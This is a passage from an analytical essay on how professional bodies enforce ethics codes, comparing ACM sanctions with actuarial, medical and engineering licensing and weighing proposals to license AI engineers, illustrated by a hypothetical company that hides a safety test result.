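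- A reviewer repeatedly took papers from other conferences and submitted them as their own work. The ban was five years.
- The organisers of several conferences added citations of their own work to other people's papers. Together with padding by their collaborators, this affected more than 100 papers. The ACM barred one person for 25 years and another for ten.

All five conditions for enforcement hold in these cases. The ACM has authority over authors, whether or not they are members, because it owns the journals and co-organises the conferences. The rules are specific. Much of the evidence is in the paper itself, where reviewers can notice it and iThenticate software can compare the text with earlier publications. A ban hurts academics because they need publications to get jobs and promotions. Authors are usually responsible for what they submit.

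The ACM has power only over its own publications. Its policy prevents it from investigating work published elsewhere, which was the subject of five of the 82 complaints in 2025. This is a bigger limitation in AI than in most of computing, because the ACM does not run NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. At the 2023 board meeting, the leaders of the ACM's group on embedded systems complained that many authors in their field now preferred the top AI conferences because they expected more prestige and citations there. A ban would inconvenience some researchers at large companies such as Google and Microsoft, which publish actively with the ACM, but a company can still release a model and a report about it without a publisher's approval.

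### The argument over naming offenders

A private penalty does less damage to a reputation and gives other people less warning. The ACM has usually shared its findings only with people who needed to know. This practice came under pressure after a years-long investigation into scientific misconduct, in which the ACM expelled one member and uncovered a collusion ring, a group of reviewers who secretly favour one another's papers. It publicly identified only one person in the ring, though it sanctioned the others and notified some of their employers.

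The ACM Council set up a committee on disclosure in June 2021. SIGARCH's *Report from the ACM Disclosure Committee* credits much of the debate to activism by SIGARCH, the ACM's computer architecture group, and by CARES, the volunteer committees that help people report misconduct. In March 2023 the disclosure committee published a proposal called Draft 2 and asked members for comments.

Under Draft 2, minor violations would have stayed private. In more serious cases, the ACM would have named the offender to the leaders of an affected community and could have told the offender's employer. It would also have published statistics and a short description of each serious violation.

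Wolf and colleagues invented an example in which a powerful researcher harasses a student volunteer at a conference and the ACM bans him from its conferences for five years. Under the existing practice, the ACM would enter the ban in its database but tell only the researcher and the student. Under Draft 2, it would also tell the leaders of the conference and of the special interest group.

The committee hoped that more openness would help people protect themselves and encourage others to report misconduct. It also took the risks seriously, because the ACM had seen communities shun offenders well beyond the official penalty, and in some cases a rumour of an investigation had harmed the accused person's career.

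An American law firm that reviewed Draft 2 thought "the risk of a defamation claim is significant". It pointed out that the ACM had no duty to name known harassers, and that a description could identify someone without naming them. Truth is a defence to defamation in American law, but proving it in court is expensive, and the ACM's finding might rest only on the balance of probabilities.

In November 2023 Ioannidis told the leaders of the ACM's special interest groups that names were confidential, and that the ACM was working on a policy to provide statistics and anonymised examples. One participant said that three young researchers had complained about an ACM fellow, one of the society's highest membership grades, and that the researchers could not tell anyone the outcome. "What kind of process is that?" the participant asked. A year later Ioannidis announced that the ACM would publish aggregate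 data on violations of the code and the harassment policy, along with sanitised versions of real cases.

Members could learn from statistics and anonymised cases what the ACM considers a violation and how often it acts, but a prospective employer could not learn from them that an applicant had broken the code. I think the ACM was right to be cautious about naming people after a confidential process run largely by volunteers, but its caution weakens the penalties.

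### Few breaches or weak detection

The ACM may get so few complaints because its members seldom break the code. The code's loose wording also makes clear breaches rarer. About half of the complaints it receives are out of scope or lack the evidence for an investigation.

But good behaviour is unlikely to be the main reason. The ACM's harassment policy produces more complaints than the code, even though it covers only ACM events, which take up a few days of a typical participant's year, while the code covers members' entire working lives. The comparison is rough, because the harassment policy also covers non-members and the ACM's conferences attract a lot of people. A more likely explanation is that people who witness misconduct at a conference know that the ACM runs the conference, while people who witness it at a company may never think of the ACM. Most of the professional developers in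 McNamara and colleagues' experiment did not know that the ACM had a code.

Detection also depends on what a society does to encourage it. Complaints about ACM publications rose from 15 in 2017 to 82 in 2025, while the ACM invested heavily in tools for investigating them. The American Physical Society approved new procedures for investigating complaints in October 2024. Complaints then rose from 17 in 2024 to 33 in 2025, according to the society's *2025 Ethics Report*, which attributes the increase to a stronger culture of speaking up. The society has an interest in that interpretation, but it seems unlikely that misconduct among physicists doubled in a year.

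People may also notice a breach and decide not to report it. At the ACM's November 2024 meeting, leaders discussing collusion rings worried that witnesses lacked the courage to come forward. Someone at a company has even more to lose, and their complaint may lead only to a confidential letter from the ACM to a colleague. Telling a manager, a regulator or a journalist would often be more useful.

So the low numbers mostly reflect weak detection and how little a complaint can achieve. They are poor evidence about how computing professionals behave. We would learn much more from an anonymous survey that asked ACM members whether they had seen a serious breach in the past year and what they did about it.

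### The omitted test result as a complaint

Suppose someone complains about the company that left the biological-weapons result out of its report. The ASA's ethics committee could not rule on the statistician's conduct. If the statistician held the new data science certificate, the certification committee could investigate, but it would probably clear someone who had written up all three results before a manager removed one. Even if the statistician had knowingly helped to hide the result, the worst penalty would be losing the certificate and the fees, and the statistician could keep the same job and stay in the ASA.

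A complaint to the ACM about the research lead would have a better chance. The statistician is the obvious person to file it, having seen what the lead removed, but belongs only to the ASA. The 2022 procedure refers to violations by "other Members", which leaves it unclear whether a non-member can complain. The chair could still open a case after a tip.

The time limit is a bigger obstacle. The 180 days start when the violation occurs, even if nobody outside the company knows about it. If outsiders learned of the omission a year after the report, the case would go ahead only if the chair agreed to hear it.

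The statistician would also take a considerable personal risk. The lead would receive a copy of the complaint and could easily guess who had written it, because so few people knew about the missing result. Retaliating against someone who reports in good faith is inconsistent with the ACM code, so the ACM could act against the lead for doing so. It could not act against the executives, who are not members, or order the company to hand over the original test results. The inquiry would have to rely on documents that the statistician, the lead or other witnesses chose to provide, and the statistician might break their contract by providing them.

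If the ACM did find against the lead, it might issue a letter of admonishment or suspend the lead for a year. The ACM sometimes informs an offender's employer, which could be disastrous for an academic who had faked data. In this case the employer's executives ordered the omission, so they would learn nothing new, and they would not have to correct the report. The proceedings would be confidential, and a participant who talked about them might be accused of violating the code. Even if the ACM upheld the complaint, readers of the report could go on believing that the company had run only two tests.

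The result might be different if the lead had submitted the same evaluation to an ACM conference, because the ACM could retract the paper and ban the lead from publishing with it for years. Readers would at least see the retraction. But somebody would still have to reveal the omission, because software that finds copied text cannot find a result that the authors left out. Of the 82 publication complaints in 2025, 62 concerned plagiarism or other disputes about authorship, and only three concerned falsified research or similar misconduct.

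Since 2023, the ACM has been exploring whether to apply its code to non-members, who would include the executives, and it had spent $5,000 on the question by mid-2024. It already enforces its harassment and publishing rules against outsiders, because it can keep them out of its events and journals. It could also ban executives who mislead the public. Gotterbarn suggested in 2018 that a company that let an employee keep bullying people at a conference might not be invited back. An AI company would probably mind losing a conference invitation much less than publishing the test result.

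## Licensing in other professions and the attempt to license software engineers

An engineer whom the ACM expels can keep the same job, because employers do not require ACM membership. Actuaries have more to lose from professional discipline. They use statistics to price insurance and to estimate how much money insurers and pension funds must hold against future claims, and theirs is probably the profession closest to statistics that has a working disciplinary system in the United States. Anyone may do actuarial calculations, but the law requires a qualified actuary's signature on certain documents, and an actuary who loses good standing can lose the right to sign them.

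### Actuaries and the right to sign

An insurer's annual statement must include an opinion on whether its reserves are adequate, signed by an actuary the insurer names as its Appointed Actuary. Insurance regulators generally want the signer to belong to a society that takes part in the profession's joint disciplinary scheme, so membership of a private society has a legal significance that ACM membership lacks. Traditional company pension plans also need valuations from an Enrolled Actuary, who holds a federal licence.

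An actuary who is qualified to sign off on work in one kind of insurance is not automatically qualified in the others. The profession's US Qualification Standards set requirements for education, continuing education and experience (normally three years). In 2025, actuaries asked the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline whether a casualty actuary, who works on risks such as car accidents, could certify health insurance rates, and whether a life insurer's Appointed Actuary could sign a health insurer's annual statement (*Annual Summary of Activities*, 2026).

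The board has heard complaints against actuaries since 1992. Some complaints never reach an investigation or a hearing. When the board does hold a hearing, it then dismisses the case, counsels the actuary or recommends a penalty. It cannot impose the penalty itself, so the societies the actuary has joined decide whether to reprimand, suspend or expel the actuary.

In 2025 the board had 24 inquiries in progress, 19 of them new, and closed nine. It dismissed one, dismissed five with guidance, counselled one actuary and recommended discipline for two. Both discipline cases involved allegations of incompetence and of doing work without the right qualifications. The board has completed 716 inquiries in its history, and 61 of them ended in a recommendation of discipline, fewer than two a year.

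The board mostly gives advice. It answered 114 confidential requests for guidance in 2025, compared with eight in 1992. Several came from actuaries whose managers had pressed them to sign defective rate filings, alter a report or accept changes to carefully developed assumptions. Thirty-one concerned the duty to report other actuaries' violations. Actuaries must report apparent, unresolved material violations, whereas ACM members need only consider reporting violations. Yet none of the inquiries in progress that year involved an alleged failure to report, so the duty may be hard to enforce.

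An actuary in the position of the statistician who analysed all three safety tests could ring a member of the board in confidence before the report came out. The actuary could then tell the executives that signing a misleading document would put their right to sign at risk. The executives could look for another actuary, but that person would face the same risk. This gives an employee some bargaining power even if nobody files a complaint, but only because an insurer cannot file its statement without an actuary's signature.

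### Discipline rates per 1,000 practitioners

Doctors attract far more complaints than actuaries. The Medical Board of California's *Enforcement Program Summary* (2026) reports 12,047 complaints about doctors in the year to June 2026, up 24% on the year before. That year the board revoked 40 doctors' licences, and another 90 doctors surrendered theirs while facing or expecting formal charges. The board put 124 on probation, also suspending three of them, and publicly reprimanded 118. It also issued 19 probationary licences and took six other actions, for a total of 397 outcomes. The board's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) counts 155,303 active licences, the best available denominator although it is a year older.

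In their nationwide *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, Oshel and Steinbrook counted only actions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise. They left out probation because they considered most of its conditions unenforceable.

The table compares these figures with the ACM's. The actuarial rates are approximate because they assume about 20,000 actuaries, roughly the membership of the American Academy of Actuaries.

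| Body and period | Complaints per 1,000 practitioners a year | Outcomes per 1,000 a year | Outcomes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, under its code, typical year | 0.05–0.1 | At most 0.05 | Any penalty |
| Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline, 2025 | About 1 | About 0.1 | Recommended discipline |
| Medical Board of California, year to June 2026 | 78 | 2.6 | Public reprimand up to revocation |
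| All US medical boards, from Oshel and Steinbrook, 2021–23 | Not counted | 0.8 | Loss or restriction of the right to practise |

The ACM does not publish how many complaints end in a penalty, so the number it investigates is used as an upper limit. About 0.8 per 1,000 doctors in California lost or gave up their licence, close to the national rate for serious actions.

Engineers are probably disciplined at a rate somewhere between those for actuaries and doctors. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Regular Quarterly Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that the board approved seven disciplinary outcomes in engineering at its November 2025 meeting: two agreed orders, two informal reprimands and three consent orders, one of them against a company. Four such meetings would produce about 28 outcomes a year. The board processed more than 5,000 applications for an engineering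 licence in its 2025 financial year alone, so the number of licensed engineers must be many times larger, and the annual rate of discipline is likely to be below one per 1,000.

Licensing does not explain the whole gap between doctors and ACM members. Doctors also have patients, who know when something has gone wrong and whom to blame. Members of the public made 6,265 of the 9,707 complaints that the Medical Board of California received in 2024–25. Other licence holders and professional societies made only 109, or about 1%, though colleagues may also have made some of the anonymous complaints. Another 727 came from reports that the law requires, such as those about malpractice settlements and hospital discipline. Licensing therefore did not lead many doctors to report one another, but it did give the state a reason to require insurers and hospitals to report what they knew.

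Licence fees also fund enforcement. The California board spent about $59.5 million on enforcement in 2024–25, including lawyers, hearings and monitoring doctors on probation. That is about $380 per licence, and most of the board's income comes from renewal fees that doctors must pay to keep working. The ACM spent $125,000 on outside lawyers and investigators in half a year, an annual rate of about $2.50 per member. That figure leaves out the ACM's own staff and volunteers, but a society whose members can resign would struggle to charge them anything like $380 for enforcement.

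Even with this money, a California case that goes through the board and then the state's lawyers takes 3.1 years on average from complaint to outcome. Licensing also does not guarantee a vigorous regulator, and Georgia's medical board is not the only weak one. Oshel and Steinbrook found that Ohio's board took serious action against 1.82 doctors per 1,000 a year, while the board in neighbouring Indiana did so against 0.17. Differences in how boards classify and report their actions could explain part of that gap.

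### Texas recognises software engineering

Texas began licensing engineers in 1937, after a school explosion in New London killed nearly 300 students and teachers. The law reserved engineering work and the title "engineer" for licence holders, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. In 1965 the legislature exempted most employees of private industry, who had been the largest group of engineers.

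The Texas board recognised software engineering as a distinct discipline in June 1998. People who worked on software had already been getting licences for almost four decades, but under headings such as electrical or control-system engineering. Speed (1999), a former executive director of the board, gives the fullest account of the change in *What Do You Mean I Can’t Call Myself a Software Engineer?*. He explained that so many people already called themselves software engineers that the old restrictions might become a hardship for business. The board wanted to give them a practical way to comply.

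The way it offered was steep. No exam in software engineering existed, so applicants had to qualify on experience:

- a degree in engineering, computer science or another mathematical or scientific subject that the board found adequate;
- 16 years of engineering work, or 12 for people with an accredited engineering degree;
- references from nine people, at least five of them licensed engineers.

The board planned to take eight years off the experience requirement for anyone who passed an exam, once somebody had written one.

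Texas defined engineering as work that needs an engineering education to do properly. Speed took this to cover software for embedded systems, power systems and mechanical or electrical devices. Banking and business software usually fell outside it, even though a failure could cost the public a lot of money. When the board investigated people for unlicensed software engineering, it often concluded that they were not doing engineering and that their only possible offence was using the word "engineering".

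Canadian regulators also moved to license software engineers in 1999. British Columbia's regulator announced its plan in June, and Ontario's followed with criteria that let candidates without an accredited engineering degree qualify by passing written exams or proving extra experience. The Ontario regulator's president cited the millennium bug as evidence that the software industry needed professional accountability.

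### Why the ACM withdrew

The ACM had been working since 1993 with the IEEE Computer Society, the computing branch of a large engineering association, to establish software engineering as a profession. They set out to define its body of knowledge, recommend a curriculum and write a code of ethics. In 1998 they created a permanent Software Engineering Coordinating Committee. At about that time the Texas board asked for help with its licensing exam, and the project turned into an argument about licences.

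In May 1999 the ACM's Council, acting on an advisory panel's report, voted to oppose licensing as "premature". The ACM stopped working on the Texas exam and asked the board to remove the ACM's name from its website, but it stayed on the joint committee. Over the next year the Council came to think that helping Texas had become the committee's main activity, and in June 2000 it withdrew from the committee too. The ACM (2002) explained its reasons in a statement by its chief executive, John White, and a former president, Barbara Simons.

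One reason was that software engineers could legally get a licence only by becoming professional engineers, and every candidate had to answer exam questions on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Studying these would take time away from software. This was a sound objection to the existing licence, though a legislature could have met it by creating a separate licence for software engineers.

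The Council's main reason was that nobody knew how to test for safety. *Not Now, Not Like This*, a column that explained the 1999 decision to members, reports that the Texas officials told the advisory panel they wanted to license software engineers to assure public safety. The panel then asked whether any test could identify people who would never write a program that endangered the public, and agreed that none could. The column adds that there are no building codes for programs.

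Some people also distrusted the regulators' motives. Canadian engineering bodies had sued Memorial University of Newfoundland for starting a software engineering programme outside its engineering faculty. Several members of the Council worried that organisations that depended on licence fees saw programmers as a growing market while traditional engineering was attracting relatively fewer people.

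A minority of the panel disagreed. They thought states would license software engineers whatever the ACM did, so the ACM should help them do it well. Some also hoped that starting to license engineers would push the field to mature. Speed thought the field was already more mature than many of its practitioners realised. He predicted that within ten years a licence would distinguish a professional from the people in the next office.

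### Whether there was enough to test

The two sides disagreed partly about what a licence means. To Speed, it meant that the holder had shown minimum competence. The ACM feared that the public would take it as an authoritative assurance that the holder could produce consistently reliable software, and concluded that the field was too immature to give that assurance.

The ACM set the standard too high when it asked for a test that would rule out all danger. No medical exam does that, and patients are still better off with doctors who have passed one. The remark about building codes is harder to answer. If a bridge collapses, investigators can compare the design with published rules for loads and materials to decide whether the engineer fell short. In 1999, a panel judging a failed program would have had few such agreed rules. A licensing exam could have tested whether candidates knew common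 techniques, but there was little evidence about which techniques prevented accidents.

Software engineering did not yet have an agreed body of knowledge. The ACM and the IEEE Computer Society were still trying to write it down, and the ACM had appointed a task force to judge whether the work was going well. The IEEE Computer Society carried on alone and published its guide in 2004. By 2013 there was enough agreement to set a national exam. This showed that experts could agree on a syllabus, but the ACM's real doubt was whether people who mastered it would write safer software, and the exam did not settle that.

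The danger of false assurance also depends on what people would do without licensing. Suppose a hospital buying software for a radiation machine skips independent testing because a licensed engineer signed the design. The licence has made patients less safe if the hospital would otherwise have paid for the testing, but a modest check on the engineer's competence is an improvement if it would not have tested the software anyway. Neither side produced evidence about which situation was more common.

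Both sides said much more about exams than about discipline, and the ACM's argument is weaker against discipline. A regulator needs deep technical knowledge to certify that someone can write safe software, but far less to punish an engineer who falsifies a test report. In the case of the omitted test result, a disciplinary panel would only have to compare the three results in the statistician's analysis with the two in the published report, which it could do without knowing how to build a safe model.

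### An exam with 81 candidates

The exam that Texas wanted was not ready until 2013. The Texas board developed it with the IEEE Computer Society, IEEE-USA and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) (NSPE, *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam*, 2018). The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which sets licensing exams for the states, offered it once a year.

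Over the first five sittings, 81 people took the software engineering licensing exam, an average of 16 a year, while the United States had more than a million software developers. Another 19 registered for April 2018. NCEES reviews any exam that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two consecutive sittings, and in February 2018 its board decided to drop this one after the April 2019 sitting.

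IEEE-USA blamed the low numbers partly on the general engineering exam that candidates had to pass first, for which many competent software engineers had the wrong background. The ACM had pointed out much the same problem years earlier. Candidates who were ready for the general exam could take a computer engineering exam, which covered embedded software, instead of the software exam, so some people who wrote code could still become licensed engineers after the software exam ended.

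A better explanation is that hardly anyone needed the licence. Most developers could work without it because employees were exempt, and the legal definition of engineering excluded much of what they did. Software engineers in Britain had also had little need for a professional credential. By 1999 they had been able to become chartered engineers for almost a decade, but Trevor Burridge, a consultant, wrote in a sidebar to Speed's article that only a small minority had done so. Employers did not mention chartered status in job advertisements because few applicants had it, which gave applicants little reason to seek it.

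The exam's failure is therefore poor evidence about whether a compulsory licence would work, because a compulsory exam would have had plenty of candidates whatever its quality. But it is evidence that prestige alone will not lead software engineers to widely adopt a voluntary licence.

### Alberta gives up the title

In Alberta, the engineering regulator, the Association of Professional Engineers and Geoscientists of Alberta (APEGA), objected when technology companies gave unlicensed staff the title "software engineer". According to BetaKit's *Government of Alberta proposes changes to clear path for tech firms*, more than 30 technology leaders complained to the premier in a 2022 open letter that the regulator was discouraging workers from moving to the province.

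On 6 November 2023, Alberta's government introduced Bill 7, which would let anyone use the title "software engineer" and allow a minister to exempt related titles from restriction. Engineers Canada's *Alberta government proposes expansion to software engineer title* explains that "professional engineer" and its abbreviation "P.Eng." would stay reserved. The legislature later passed the bill.

Nagendran (2023), APEGA's chief executive, told members about the change the same day in *Notification of Changes to the Engineering and Geoscience Professions Act*. He called title protection vital to public safety and blamed lobbying by technology companies. APEGA had offered a compromise, that unlicensed people add "non-registered" after the title, but the government turned it down. He also pointed out that the bill did not change the rules on engineering work, so anyone practising engineering in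 the technology industry still needed a licence and any company providing engineering services still needed a permit.

Three days later, a court ruled against APEGA in its case against Getty Images, an American picture agency, over the use of the title. Global News' *Engineers Canada urges Alberta to reconsider change to rules around engineer title* reports that the judge found "no property in the title 'software engineer'" when the people using it did not suggest that APEGA had licensed them. He also found no clear breach involving a possible public harm that would justify an injunction. According to Mondaq's *Software Engineer an Industry Norm or a Professional Designation*, the court also held that technology employees who use the title are not practising engineering. If so, the licence that Alberta kept applies to very little of the software industry.

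Engineers Canada's *Canada’s engineering regulators united in opposition to Alberta’s Bill 7* (2023) reports that the engineering regulators of every province and territory protested to the premier in a joint letter on 10 November. The regulators are right that a title loses its meaning if anyone can use it, but by 2023 the public had heard ordinary programmers called "software engineers" for decades, and few people can have thought the title meant that the state had tested someone's competence. Protecting it would have done little for safety unless the regulator could also decide which software only a licensed person may write.

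### Whether licensing raises quality or prices

Even when licensing works, it keeps out people who could have done the job. Economists usually measure its effects by comparing places with strict and loose rules for the same occupation. The White House's review of this research, *Occupational Licensing* (2015), reported that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in nine of the eleven studies on prices, but with better quality in only two of the twelve on quality.

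Later work on home repairs supports the same conclusion. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin, Larsen and colleagues, 2020) studied a large website for hiring tradespeople such as plumbers and painters. Customers paid far more attention to reviews and prices than to whether someone had a licence. Stricter state licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers. Satisfaction is an imperfect measure of quality, because homeowners can judge a coat of paint but may not discover bad wiring until it causes a fire.

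Health care outcomes can be measured more objectively. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier, Park and colleagues, 2016) compared states that restrict what nurse practitioners may do without a doctor with states that give them more freedom. The restrictions raised the price of a child's routine check-up by between 3% and 16%, and there was no sign that they reduced infant deaths or malpractice premiums.

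The best evidence in favour of licensing comes from midwifery in the early twentieth century. American states and cities began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, which allowed Anderson, Brown, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, to compare places before and after licensing. They estimate that it cut deaths among mothers by about 7%. Many midwives then had no formal training, their clients could not easily judge their skill, and a mistake could kill. Midwives could also be taught simple practices that saved lives, such as hygiene. Safety-critical software is closer to midwifery than to house painting in the first three respects, but in 1999 nobody could name a similarly simple practice to teach software engineers.

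Licensing usually raises prices, but it raises quality only under some conditions. Almost all of this research concerns the requirements for entering an occupation. It provides much less evidence about the value of being able to remove practitioners later, and a government can have that power without imposing entry requirements. New South Wales, for example, lets people practise many alternative therapies without a licence or exam, but holds them to a code of conduct and can ban those who seriously breach it.

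## The case for licensing AI engineers, premise by premise

When the ACM debated licensing in 1999, some of its advisers hoped that licences would push software engineering to mature. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma made a similar argument for AI in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), which argues that the United States should require a licence to build commercial AI. She sees the field's immaturity as a reason to introduce licensing, because it would force engineers to agree on standards.

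### What Sharma proposes

Under Sharma's plan, Congress would create a federal licensing board. States license most professions, but she thinks AI crosses borders too easily for state licensing. The federal government already licenses pilots and the operators of nuclear reactors. Applicants would need to complete accredited training and show that they are competent. Very few AI degrees require courses in safety, security or ethics, and she would make these courses compulsory.

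The board and the professional associations would write binding technical and ethical standards. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke them, and a tribunal would hear the case. Penalties would range from censure, fines and extra training to the loss of the licence, which would end the engineer's career in commercial AI. People harmed by a badly built system could also sue the engineer for malpractice. She expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, and therefore to be more hesitant to ask for risky work.

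Professions can abuse such powers by lowering their own standards, ignoring misconduct or keeping competitors out. Sharma proposes several safeguards:

- The board would have as many non-practising engineers as practising ones, and would also include members of the public.
- The government would fund the board properly and open its disciplinary process to public view.
- A separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), could enforce the standards.
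- The FTC would also use competition law against a board that restricted entry for its members' benefit. A 2015 Supreme Court ruling on North Carolina's dental board cleared the way for this.
- Legislatures would not write the standards into statutes, where they soon go out of date.

The argument for all this depends on five premises:

1. AI harms people because of decisions that engineers make.
2. Engineers could make those decisions differently.
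3. The field can write standards that separate good decisions from bad ones.
4. Engineers will enforce those standards against one another.
5. The benefit exceeds the cost of keeping people out of the field.

Whether engineers could decide differently depends on how much power they have inside their companies. The other four premises could be false even if engineers had plenty of power.

### Whether harm starts with engineering decisions

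Sharma distinguishes technical errors, which make a system inaccurate, from ethical errors, which make it illegitimate. Training a model on house prices in Seattle and using it in Oaxaca is a technical error, while training one on data that violates people's privacy is an ethical one.

Her best example is the hundreds of AI tools that developers built during the pandemic to diagnose Covid-19 or predict its course, some within four weeks. Researchers who examined 62 such models found none fit for clinical use, and reviewers blamed basic errors in training and testing. Some hospitals were already using tools like these. An exam and the fear of a malpractice suit might well have stopped many of those products.

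Many of her other examples have less to do with bad engineering. Criminals use AI to imitate a relative's voice and demand a ransom, and others use it to make fake intimate images of women. Better safeguards might stop some of this, but the user initiates the harm.

Bryan Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) classifies AI harms more carefully. Some come from incorrect output, and others from a system that accurately reproduces an existing injustice. Either kind can be accidental, intended or the result of misuse that the developer could have foreseen. A self-driving car crash is an accidental error, but a company may profile people in a discriminatory way on purpose and with great accuracy. Competence helps most with the accidents, though Choi expects even competent people to build systems that sometimes do harm, because a model only approximates the world.

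An engineer's choice can also be political. American courts have used an algorithm called COMPAS to help set bail and sentences. A high score meant much the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. But among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were more than twice as likely to have received a higher risk score. When reoffending rates differ between groups, no design can equalise both measures. Sharma is right that engineers now choose which measure to equalise, but more skill would not remove the need to choose, and a legislature has a better claim to decide. She would not want engineers to settle such matters alone either, and proposes training them to work with outside experts.

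Incompetence is even less likely to cause trouble at a frontier developer. In the case of the omitted test result, the engineers and the statistician did competent work, so no exam would have prevented the deception. A licence could have helped only by giving the research lead a reason to refuse.

Sharma (2023), in *Setting a Higher Bar*, had already answered a version of this objection, the view that AI development really starts with boards and executives. She replied that they lack the expertise to know what is feasible or advisable. A hospital's board sets the budget, but it cannot make cuts that would force doctors to commit malpractice. This is a good argument for giving engineers a way to resist, but in making it Sharma concedes that the pressure to do harm can come from above.

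Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, thought that blaming individuals lets companies off too lightly. Large teams build AI systems, perhaps nobody understands a whole system, and investigators can rarely trace a problem to one person or action.

Sharma would hold the person who gives final approval to an AI product responsible for all of it. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee applied the same rule after a walkway collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in 1981 and killed 114 people. One engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, and he argued afterwards that each engineer answered only for his own part of the work. The committee held that the engineer whose seal approves a design answers for all of it.

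Under a rule like this, a tribunal would know whom to discipline. The rule would be less effective at preventing mistakes, because the person signing off a frontier model would depend on the work of hundreds of colleagues and could check only a little of it. It would work much better in the case of the omitted test result, because the research lead knew what was missing and signing the report would have been a deliberate deception.

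### Whether the field can write standards

Sharma admits that the ACM code and the guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, are "threadbare" next to medical guidelines. Her model for better standards is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on one edition, reviewing research, testing drafts and taking public comments.

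That model fits poorly with the claim that professions can keep up with technology better than governments can. If AI engineers had begun such a manual in late 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, they would have finished in late 2026. They could publish short rules sooner and revise them often, but short rules are roughly what the field already has.

Sharma argues that AI can have proper standards even if building a model is more of an art than a science, as some doubters say, because doctors and lawyers describe their own work the same way. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and still have rules about how to prescribe them. A profession can start by banning the worst practices and add detail later.

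Sharma's own examples show how unsettled the details are. In her 2023 article, she cited red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, as one sign that AI already had standards, and noted that a White House order required it. In her 2025 article, she listed the same requirement among the rules that officials may have adopted without enough expertise, because the method was "untested". Both descriptions can be true, since engineers may agree that they should attack their own systems before release without knowing how much safety a successful test demonstrates.

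Mittelstadt is often a useful source for critics of the comparison with medicine. He reviewed the principles that at least 84 initiatives had published for AI, and listed four things that medicine has and AI development lacks:

- a common aim, the patient's health, and a legal duty to put the patient first;
- a long professional history with established norms;
- proven methods for turning principles into practice;
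- legal and professional accountability.

None of these is a decisive objection to licensing. Civil engineers have no patients either, but they owe a duty to the people who will cross their bridges. Medicine had a poor record when it began to professionalise. In the mid-1800s, by one account that Sharma cites, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and trained surgeons would drop an instrument and carry on without sterilising it again. The purpose of a licensing board would be to supply the methods and the accountability. Mittelstadt was criticising the belief that principles are enough without enforcement, and he himself recommended licensing the developers of high-risk systems.

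He also observes that doctors often see quite soon whether a treatment worked, whereas AI developers may never learn how their decisions affected people. This is harder to answer, because a profession improves its standards by studying its failures, and its members have to learn of them first. Sharma hopes that licensed engineers would share incident reports between companies, as airlines do, but a plane crash is easier to notice than harm caused by an AI developer's decisions.

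### Malpractice without a licence

Choi would rely on the courts. In an ordinary negligence case, the jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. In a malpractice case, the jury asks whether the defendant followed the accepted practices of the profession, even if the jurors think those practices are foolish. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm no matter how careful they were.

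Choi thinks the malpractice standard suits work that requires judgement because the science is uncertain, inevitably has some bad outcomes even when people do it well, and is essential to society. He argued in earlier work that ordinary software development meets these conditions, but he is less sure about AI.

| Rule | What the court asks | When Choi would use it for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Did the system cause the harm? | Now, while society can still do without AI |
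| Malpractice | Did the developer follow accepted practice? | Later, for work that remains a matter of judgement |
| Ordinary negligence | Did the developer take reasonable care? | Later, for work on which experts agree |

A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal that recommends legal scholarship, also preferred strict liability for the near term. Choi's main reason, in 2024, was that AI was not yet essential, so it would matter less if strict rules led companies to offer less of it. That reason weakens as more people come to depend on AI.

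Sharma attributes Choi's doubts to the youth of the field and its lack of agreed standards. Choi does say that people disagree about what AI developers owe the public. But in his theory, disagreement among experts is a reason to use the malpractice standard, because juries then have no firmer guide than professional custom. Choi hesitates to apply that standard to AI partly because he expects AI experts to agree more than software engineers do.

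That expectation comes from how people build and test AI. Programmers write conventional software line by line, and it can fail at any point, so testing some parts reveals little about the rest. AI developers mostly take existing software, adjust a few settings and let the data shape the model. They can hold back part of the data, often between a fifth and a half, and measure how well the model handles examples left out of its training.

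The measurements are weakest where frontier developers most need them. Choi concedes that models often do worse in the real world than in tests, and that checking a system's novel output is much harder than scoring its answers to known questions. Nobody has a set of correct answers showing which models could help an amateur make a biological weapon, so experts may keep disagreeing about this kind of test for a long time.

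The two scholars also disagree about whether an occupation must be licensed before its members can be held liable for malpractice. American courts have refused to treat computer specialists as professionals, partly because no licensing law covered them, and Sharma concludes that licensing has to come first. Choi thinks the courts should look at the nature of the work instead. Judges first applied the malpractice standard to doctors and lawyers when both professions were still badly organised.

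A standard that follows custom has a weakness in a small industry. If all the frontier developers routinely left alarming results out of their reports, a research lead who did the same could defend it as accepted practice. Sharma would avoid this by having a board write the rules, which is an advantage of her plan over malpractice suits alone. A tribunal could also act on the deception itself before anyone was injured, whereas a court would probably dismiss a suit over the omitted test result because nobody had yet been injured.

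The premise about standards is partly true. The field could already require engineers to report all their safety tests or explain what they left out, because a tribunal can check that without deciding how safe the model is. The field is much further from a standard for how dangerous a model may be before its makers have to keep it off the market.

### Whether engineers would discipline one another

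Congress could give a federal board powers that the ACM lacks, such as demanding the original test results, questioning witnesses, and barring an engineer from working for any developer in the country. Codes also seem to need enforcement to be effective. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which codes reduced unethical behaviour only when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

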